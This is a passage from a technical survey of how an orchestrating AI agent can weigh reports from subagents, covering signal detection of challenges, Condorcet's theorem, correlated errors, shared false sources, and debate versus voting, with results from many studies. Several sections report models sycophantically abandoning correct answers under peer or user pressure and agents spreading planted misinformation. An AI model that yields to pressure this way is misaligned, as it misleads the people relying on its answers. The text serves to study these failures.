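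Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate an agent's readiness to give way from its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. They use signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of correct challenges that the agent accepts and *F* the share of wrong challenges that it accepts. Then:

*discrimination = z(H) − z(F)*

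*reluctance = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1.

Suppose an orchestrator accepts 84 percent of correct objections and 50 percent of wrong ones. After a new instruction makes it more suspicious, it accepts 50 percent of correct objections and 16 percent of wrong ones. Its discrimination is 1 in both cases, and only its reluctance has changed, from −0.5 to 0.5. If 25 of every 100 objections are correct, it used to accept 21 correct ones and about 38 wrong ones, and it now accepts about 12 of each. It makes fewer bad changes, but it also rejects half of the correct objections.

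Basta and colleagues tested seven models under pressure from simulated users. Only the GPT-6 models were good at telling correct challenges from wrong ones. Telling models to change an answer only on evidence they could check mostly changed how readily they gave way, and made only one model better at telling the challenges apart. Users are not subagents, but Hussain and Nielbo found much the same with peers. They measured resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. The table shows how six methods changed these shares on MMLU, with the results for reasoning split by type of subject.

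| Method | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Simplify the question | +5.1 points | −5.8 points |
| Tell the model to think independently | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Ask it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 points | −15.3 points |
| Ask it to decide on the merits | +4.9 points | −10.7 points |
| Reason first, where the answer can be worked out | +7.2 points | +9.6 points |
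| Reason first, where the answer has to be recalled | +0.9 points | −1.3 points |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "merits" instruction themselves to avoid favouring either side, but it still reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. They explain that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look the same within the exchange. A prompt can change how strongly a model favours its own answer, but it gives the model no way to determine when it should.

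Both measures improved in subjects such as mathematics and physics when the model reasoned first, because it could work out the answer without relying on its peers. Reasoning first didn't help with recalled facts, and a company's revenue is closer to a recalled fact than to a physics problem. It can also entrench a mistake. Qu and colleagues found that a model may keep following its own faulty reasoning even when every peer gives the right answer.

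Anthropic makes the same argument about its own two experiments. A listener does badly in the test with one lying scout if it is too trusting, while a group does badly in the hidden-profile test if it trusts a lone member too little. Making a model more or less trusting overall would therefore improve one result and worsen the other. Claude Mythos 5 still did well on both tests. Its accuracy stayed near 85 percent as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. A more capable model can thus avoid part of the trade-off by judging each report better, which a general instruction doesn't teach it to do.

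Anthropic points to human institutions that make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. An orchestrator could likewise base its trust in a report on what supports it.

### Checking the point of disagreement

When two reports conflict, for example over a revenue figure, the orchestrator can ask both subagents for the document, page and financial year, then check the cited pages itself or send another agent to do it. It doesn't have to decide which subagent is more trustworthy. Both figures may be correct, for different years.

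*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in a similar way. It breaks each agent's reasoning into steps, merges the steps that agents share, and finds the points where they diverge. A model then reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, and chooses the better supported branch. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the system found the right answer in 65.35 percent of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. A model that judged the agents' full answers did so in 6.70 percent, and a majority vote gets none of these cases right by definition. When the majority was right, the system kept the majority's answer 97.28 percent of the time. It also used about 45 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the judge, because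 it read only the parts in dispute.

The system needs at least one agent to have the right answer, and the models in the test were small. The check is also blind, so the orchestrator would still need the filing to settle the revenue figure.

How often is a lone dissenter right? In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), agents split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions after a debate, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5 percent. An orchestrator that always sided with the two would have thrown away a correct answer on one question in ten. One that always sided with the dissenter would have been wrong three times out of four. A perfect check of every split would have recovered about one correct answer for every four checks, which is a good return when the check means opening one page. (Whether the two agents in the majority count as two pieces of evidence is the subject of the next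 section.)

A dissenting subagent's evidence should move its report up the queue if someone can open that evidence. Basta and colleagues found that citations the models couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling right from wrong. Appointing a subagent to disagree for the sake of it doesn't replace evidence that can be checked. Hussain and Nielbo found that one peer with the right answer reduced how often models abandoned correct answers on MMLU, from 22.8 to 15.3 percent. An extra peer with another wrong answer made little difference.

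The TrustFork results also suggest that the subagent that made the disputed claim should not check it, and that a model from a different family is preferable. After a correction from the same family, orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0 percent of tasks, compared with 3.3 percent after a correction from another family. While the check is under way, the orchestrator should keep both revenue figures out of its briefs.

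## When does agreement among subagents count as evidence?

Agreement between subagents is good evidence if each could have erred independently of the other. Suppose two subagents report revenue of $389 million and a third reports $412 million. The orchestrator can choose by majority vote, but if one inaccurate page or a shared habit of reasoning would have misled both subagents in the majority, their agreement is little better than a single report.

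### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that choose between two verdicts. Its two main conditions are that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the jury grows.

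Suppose each voter is independently right 70 percent of the time. In a jury of three, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. In a jury of nine, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time in a jury of three and 27 percent in a jury of nine.

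The margin also matters. Each vote from a voter who is right 70 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and opposing votes cancel out. If the prior odds are even, a five-to-four verdict justifies only 70 percent confidence, the same as a single vote, while a unanimous verdict from nine voters justifies 99.95 percent.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out that larger juries are not always better if their members differ in ability. If one voter is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, the majority is right 79 percent of the time, so the orchestrator would do better to rely on the best voter alone.

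### The effective number of votes

Language models often fail on the same questions. The correlation between two subagents' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If two subagents are each right 70 percent of the time and ρ is 0.4, one is wrong in 58 percent of the cases where the other is wrong, compared with 30 percent if their errors were independent.

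The effective number of votes is how many independent voters would carry as much information as a panel of *N* correlated ones:

*effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

Nine voters with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 count as 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of voters who are right. With independent voters of accuracy *p*, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. A correlation of ρ between voters multiplies the variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ, so it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ, as Yang and colleagues show. Even a very large panel will have questions that most of its members get wrong.

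*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the accuracy of a majority from the effective number of votes. If nine voters are each right 70 percent of the time and the correlation between their votes, ρ, is 0.4, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time by this approximation. Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent votes, gives 90 percent.

### What the formula leaves out

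The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate the voters are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels of models judge which of two responses was better. Five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, gave ten votes that were worth 3.75 independent ones. The votes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together worth only 1.41. But the small models' majority vote was right 60 percent of the time (counting ties as errors), while the larger models' was right 93 percent of the time.

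The formula also uses only the correlation between pairs of voters, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that that correlation doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Suppose three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.4. If every mistake is made either by one voter alone or by all three, the majority is right 83 percent of the time, which is more often than if the voters were independent. If every mistake is made by at least two voters, the majority is right only 57 percent of the time. The formula gives 1.67 votes in both cases.

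An orchestrator can therefore use the effective number of votes as a warning that a panel is weaker than it looks. To predict how often the panel's majority will be right, the orchestrator needs to test the panel on questions with known answers.

### Five subagents that read the same false page

Suppose all five subagents look up the company's revenue and open the same web page, which wrongly gives it as $412 million. The orchestrator receives five matching reports. The first is evidence for the figure, because the page could have been right, but the other four add nothing, because any subagent that reads that page will report $412 million whether or not the figure is true.

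An orchestrator can't tell from the wording of two reports whether one was copied from the other. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) considers two matching reports from sources that are each right 70 percent of the time. The orchestrator should be 84.5 percent confident if the reports are independent, but only 70 percent confident if the second is a copy of the first. The reports look identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only their contents can give the right confidence in both.

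Bara tested this with memos about the quarterly revenue of 300 fictional companies. A small language model read each memo and reported the total revenue it calculated. The study then used one or more reports on a company to compute a range that should have contained its true revenue 95 percent of the time if the reports were independent. With one report, the range contained the true revenue 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so only 26 percent of the time, because the range had narrowed around the memo's own error. With 16 reports, the range contained the true revenue 40 percent of the time when they were all based on one memo and 93 percent of the time when each was based on a different memo.

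Similar wording was a poor guide to which reports shared a source. Bara tried a method that grouped reports by how alike their explanations were. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the information was presented differently, but by only 0.04 when the real number of sources quadrupled.

Several readings of one source can still be worth more than one reading, because a second reader may catch the first one's mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much more they are worth when each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

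When the prompt stated exactly how dependent the reports were, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source once improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports erred independently. With independent errors, the instruction also made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it exactly and discarded real evidence. Such a rule is therefore best kept for reports that merely repeat a source.

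Without such information, repetition can be more persuasive than new evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four older models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed the answer in 69.8 to 76.5 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 62.9 to 67.6 percent for different documents. Repetition can also drown out evidence that appears only once. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B received every fact relevant to a set of puzzles, but repeating some of the facts up to eight times cut its accuracy from 75 to 25 percent.

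An orchestrator should trace matching reports to their origins before counting them as separate evidence. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two claims as independent only if each has an identifiable original source and those sources don't overlap. Asking each subagent for its source's address and the passage it used would show when five matching reports all came from one page. This test can still miss a common origin that nobody recorded, such as a press release that two news articles both used.

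### Different models with the same mistakes

Subagents can also share errors because they run on the same model or similar ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items in fact checking, mathematics, code review and a test of common misconceptions. Repeated runs of one model voted almost identically, and taking a majority of three such runs brought almost no improvement.

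*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) explains that as an orchestrator samples one model more often, the vote settles on whichever answer that model gives most often to the question. If that answer is wrong, more votes make it more likely to win. In the paper's tests of 13 small models on school mathematics, a single answer was right 34 percent of the time, and at least one of 30 answers was right 54 percent of the time. Voting closed almost none of that gap.

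Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people gave. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. Each test had 1,000 items.

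| Dataset | Effective votes, out of 9 | Majority accuracy | Best single model | Predicted majority accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. An orchestrator relying on Condorcet's theorem would have expected almost no errors among those unanimous answers.

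The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody would know in advance which model was best. On MNLI, the average model was right about 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel did better than a model chosen at random. Some MNLI and SNLI items are ambiguous, but even on the MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

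Kohli tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy. New wording, a different order of options and more random sampling made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Weighting votes by past accuracy, or using a statistical method that infers each model's error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent voters. Weights designed to offset the correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. ("Should reports be weighted by confidence or by track record?" covers weighted votes.)

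Majority voting also did worse than the best single model in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. If 15 voters with the same average accuracy had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

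Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90 to 91.5 percent, which was still below the 93.3 percent of the three frontier models on their own.

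Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity brings only a modest benefit. If two agents accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, they both accept the same false claim with probability:

*ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))*

If two agents each accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both agents accept the same false claim about 10 percent of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8 percent. Reducing each agent's error rate to 15 percent, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 7 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. An orchestrator choosing a second agent should therefore look first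 at that agent's accuracy on the task.

They also describe how to find some shared errors without knowing the truth, by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If two subagents each accept both "revenue rose" and "revenue fell", they share a mistake. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the models' false agreements, depending on the dataset. It would not expose the $412 million figure if both subagents consistently believed it.

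### Votes cast after seeing other votes

Even subagents with different sources and models lose their independence if they read one another's answers before voting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if four subagents follow a fifth, the five votes provide only as much evidence as one.

This is the easiest kind of dependence for an orchestrator to prevent, since it only has to collect the answers before sharing them. If the subagents have already talked, it can count the answers they gave beforehand. ("Does debate between subagents remove false claims?" compares voting with discussion.)

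### How many subagents should have to agree?

For an orchestrator, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are rarely equally bad, but a simple majority vote treats them as if they were. An orchestrator that rejects a correct revenue figure may have to run one more search, while accepting a wrong one can spoil the whole report.

Suppose five subagents each approve 80 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones. The table shows the results under three rules. In the last column, a misleading page makes all five approve the same 10 percent of false claims, and they vote independently on the rest.

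| Approvals required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, independent errors | False claims accepted, with the misleading page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 10% |

If errors are independent and true and false claims are equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three when a false acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. With the misleading page, even a unanimity rule accepts 10 percent of false claims, a hundred times as many as when errors are independent, and it still rejects two-thirds of true ones.

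Unanimity can be weaker evidence than a split vote. In the example with the misleading page, five approvals have a likelihood ratio of 3.2, while exactly four have a ratio of 31, because the dissenting vote rules out the page having misled all five subagents. Li and Hai show that this reversal can occur when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

They also measured how much a better threshold helps. They estimated each model's approval rates and the correlations on half the items, chose a threshold for each panel, and tested it on the other half. Their measure of loss combined both kinds of error, weighted by how serious each kind was.

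| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs. Also accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases but reduced the loss by only a further 1.73. With either method, an orchestrator needs questions with known answers to estimate how often its subagents approve true and false claims.

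No threshold removes the errors that all the subagents share. In Li and Hai's model, a simple majority of infinitely many equally able agents would still be wrong with probability:

*Φ(−z(p) / √ρ)*

Here *z* is the same conversion to the normal curve as in the previous section, and Φ reverses it. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the agents' underlying assessments, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. This ρ averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families. At that value and *p* = 0.8, a single agent is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a majority vote of infinitely many agents is wrong 14 percent of the time.

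### When a majority is still worth having

Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose each subagent finds the right revenue figure 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong figures, each 10 percent of the time. No figure is likely to win a majority, but with enough independent subagents the right one will almost certainly get the most votes. Any two of these subagents are both right 16 percent of the time and give the same wrong figure 6 percent of the time, so a figure they agree on is right 73 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a figure from one subagent.

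Careless errors tend to be scattered across different wrong answers. One subagent reads the wrong column, another takes last year's figure and a third drops a digit. But on the Colombian law questions, most of the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. An exact figure that several subagents found separately is therefore better evidence than the same number of matching answers to a yes-or-no question.

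A vote can also reject a false claim that only a minority of the subagents report. If each of five subagents independently has a 20 percent chance of relying on the page with the $412 million figure, the chance that at least three of them rely on it is about 6 percent. If all five take the first result of the same search, that chance rises to 20 percent. An orchestrator that plans to hold a vote should send its subagents to different sources.

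Having someone review the votes does not make up for subagents sharing a source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time under majority voting. The rate stayed above half even when a judge who could read the original material reviewed their answers.

A simple majority is a sensible default where these conditions hold. Hossain and colleagues built a system that used 100 labelled examples to choose between a simple majority and more elaborate rules. It chose the simple majority on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy.

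### Why short answers suit voting better than reports

Voting works only when several subagents answer the same question in a form that the orchestrator can compare, such as "What was last year's revenue?" The five original reports can't be put to a vote because each covers a different subject (finances, products, competitors, lawsuits or management). Even if all five subagents wrote about finances, the orchestrator would have to split their reports into claims and decide which ones meant the same thing. A claim that appears in only one report should not be treated as outvoted, since the other four subagents may never have looked into it.

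Voting on each claim separately can also produce a report that contradicts itself. Suppose three subagents estimate a company's revenue, the size of its market and its market share:

| Subagent | Revenue | Market size | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% |
| B | $400 million | $4 billion | 10% |
| C | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Majority | $400 million | $2 billion | 10% |

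Each subagent's figures are consistent with one another, but the figures chosen by majority vote are not, because $400 million is 20 percent of $2 billion. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. An orchestrator can avoid it by using the majority vote only for the revenue and the market size, then calculating the share itself.

For longer tasks, *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tells the agent that combines the results to "count evidence, not trajectories", where a trajectory is the record of one agent's run. A single run in which a tool clearly returned the answer counts for more than many runs that reached a different answer by reasoning alone.

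## Does debate between subagents remove false claims?

Unlike a vote, debate uses the subagents' reasons as well as their answers, so one subagent that has read the filing could in principle persuade four that haven't. Debate can take two forms. In group debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. After a few rounds, the system takes a vote or adopts the answer the group has agreed on. In judged debate, two agents argue for opposite answers, and a separate judge picks one.

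An orchestrator is in much the same position as the judge, since it has to choose between accounts of documents it hasn't read. The evidence for judged debate is also better, although it depends on conditions many systems don't meet.

### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

Group debate gives a system both several answers and a discussion, and either could explain an improvement. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two and models debate mathematically, treating each agent's belief much like an urn of coloured balls.

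Suppose that an agent's urn holds six balls for $389 million, the right revenue figure, and four for $412 million. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it gives the right figure 60 percent of the time. It then reads every agent's answer, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each one. (In the formal version, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which also represents the agent's uncertainty about its own probabilities.) Its new belief in the right answer is:

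*(balls for the right answer + agents that gave the right answer) / (all balls + all agents)*

If five agents start with identical urns, an average of three will give the right figure. Each agent's belief in that figure then goes from 6/10 to 9/15, which is still 0.6. Belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five are right, and falls to 7/15, or 0.47, if only one is. Averaged over all possible rounds, the gains and losses cancel, so the expected belief stays at 0.6 however long the agents talk. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and a gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

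The result holds only if each agent believes in the right answer as strongly, on average, as the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, because they start with the same balls and add the same ones. In a mixed group, a weak agent's belief in the right answer rises on average when it reads stronger agents, and a strong agent's falls when it reads weaker ones. Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale in such a group.

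A more questionable assumption is that every answer adds one ball, however good or bad the reasons behind it. If right answers come with better arguments, and agents can recognise those arguments, a right answer should add more than a wrong one. The theorem therefore shows only that agents gain nothing on average if they just count their peers' answers. Experiments have to establish whether real agents do more than count.

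Even in the model, discussion can make a majority vote slightly less accurate. Before the five agents talk, their answers are independent and a majority vote is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round, each agent is as accurate as before, but their beliefs have all moved in the same direction, and a vote is right 67.5 percent of the time.

### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning. They compared debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy for two small models.

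| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, all agents read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, all agents read one another, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, such as medical questions answered by Qwen, but not on average. The agents' average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

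The worst design was the one most like an orchestrator with subagents, in which a central agent read all the answers and wrote a new one each round. It was less accurate than a single agent working alone. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 43 percent after two rounds with this design, compared with 99 percent for a vote. A stronger central model might do better, but an orchestrator that receives five short answers should still tally them with ordinary software before trying to synthesize them.

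The researchers also tried to bias debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave a right answer could never change it. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83 percent, so agents often reach right answers during debate and then abandon them. But this version needs someone who already knows the answer. In a more realistic version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This was more accurate than ordinary debate, but its average never exceeded that of a plain vote.

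### Three agents and a false passage

Unlike the identical agents in the urn model, a real subagent may have read something false. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B). They built a dataset, MINT, with 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions about everyday reasoning, facts and moral judgement. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by at most 6 points, and the style of the false passage made little difference.

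The researchers gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of the three agents in each debate, presenting it as extra information. No agent had instructions to deceive. The agents talked for up to five turns, then either voted or adopted the last speaker's answer, a method the researchers call consensus. The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so the effects are larger than they would be for a typical passage in the set.

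The study compares each debate with an exposure-matched baseline, in which the same number of agents see the false passage but no agents talk to each other. For the baseline, the researchers took the majority of three independent answers from the same model, with the passage in the prompt for one, two or three of them. A debate with one misinformed agent usually ends with the right answer, and the baseline shows whether discussion contributed to that result.

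With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote. In an independent vote, the other two agents can outvote the misinformed one, but debate gives it a chance to persuade them first.

When agents disagreed, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed peer's. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often, so it had more chances to change their answers. It also did more damage when it spoke last, because under consensus the last speaker decides the answer.

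True information sometimes spread better than false information. On the everyday reasoning questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 percent of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25 to 28 percent of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions and disappeared for one model. Perhaps the true passages supported answers the other agents were already likely to give.

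With two or three misinformed agents, debate did better than the independent vote in most cases. It recovered up to 24 points of accuracy when the debate ended in a vote, and up to 29 under consensus. GLM and GPT-OSS improved on all three kinds of question. Llama improved on moral questions, and on factual ones when all three agents had the passage, but it scored 7 points below the baseline on everyday reasoning.

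Discussion can help here because an independent vote fails once two of the three agents believe the passage. Many agents don't believe it, and a lone misinformed agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30 to 64 percent of debates. So even when all three have read the passage, one may still give the right answer, and the others may recognise it. Becker and colleagues add that the last speaker can weigh the whole exchange, while a vote only counts answers. The debaters also had several turns to think and the independent agents had one, so some of the recovery may have come from reconsidering the question.

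When all three agents had read the false passage, they were still 16 to 45 points less accurate after debating than a single agent that had not read it. An orchestrator that suspects most of its subagents used the same bad page would therefore do better to send one of them to a different source than to have them discuss the page.

A simpler remedy was a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some cases and made no clear difference in the rest. When the passage was true or absent, the warning changed accuracy under voting by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

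This seems to contradict the earlier finding that general suspicion makes agents reject good information too. But here the warning concerned a particular passage, and the agents could fall back on their own knowledge. The tests were also too small to rule out a modest harmful effect. If an agent can't recall a company's revenue, a warning might make it doubt a false figure but couldn't give it the right one.

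Adding a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers but never raised accuracy. The agents had already stated their solutions by then, so Becker and colleagues suggest that a remedy has to come during the discussion. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the independent vote.

### A second look without peers

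If debaters improve partly because they reconsider the question, they might do as well without reading other agents' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers, short explanations and stated confidence before revising. In isolated self-correction, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a further control, agents read explanations of unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote, and the most common answer won.

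The agents answered school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated explanations | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
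| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction did better than debate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. It also used less than half as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen agent answering once was right only 25.6 percent of the time, so anyone who compared debate only with that figure would have concluded that debate worked very well.

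Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate can fail. One is sycophantic conformity, in which agents drop their own answer for the most common one. Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. On GSM-Hard, agents conformed nearly as much when they read only two peers instead of nine.

Another is contextual fragility, in which the extra text disrupts an agent's reasoning whether or not the agent agrees with its peers. Ministral's agents abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers on GSM-Hard, and agreement within the team fell. But the test's token limit may largely explain this. Agents had 350 tokens per turn, and Ministral wrote more after reading its peers' answers, so it often ran out of space before giving a final answer. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82 percent of its answers were invalid. The researchers raised the limit to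 1,024 tokens for the results in the table but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard.

The remaining route is consensus collapse, in which at least one agent has the right answer but the team chooses another. This happened on 6 to 32 percent of questions, depending on the model and test. Those figures don't show that debate caused the wrong choice, since agents that vote without debating can also outvote the one that is right. On GSM-Hard, the team of Qwen agents failed to choose a right answer that at least one of them had on 5.7 percent of problems after debate and 9.3 percent after self-correction.

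The share of problems for which at least one agent still had the right answer is better evidence against debate. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, that share was 64.5 percent after debate and 70.3 percent after self-correction. In 100 cases, Ministral's team failed after debate but succeeded after self-correction. In 56 of those cases, a majority of its agents had the right answer before the debate.

Individual agents can seem to benefit from debate even when the team doesn't. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9 percent of their right ones, a pattern the researchers call constructive. But about 60 percent of the answers were right, so the gains and losses were both close to 8 answers in every 100. This almost exactly matches the prediction of Choi and colleagues' model that debate produces no net change.

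These are small models. Larger ones might use their peers' reasons better, but the researchers' preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model found more conformity, at 95.4 percent.

### Puzzles where discussion helped

Group debate has done much better on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either. Three agents proposed a full solution, debated the characters one at a time, and then voted on each character's role. The share of puzzles they solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight.

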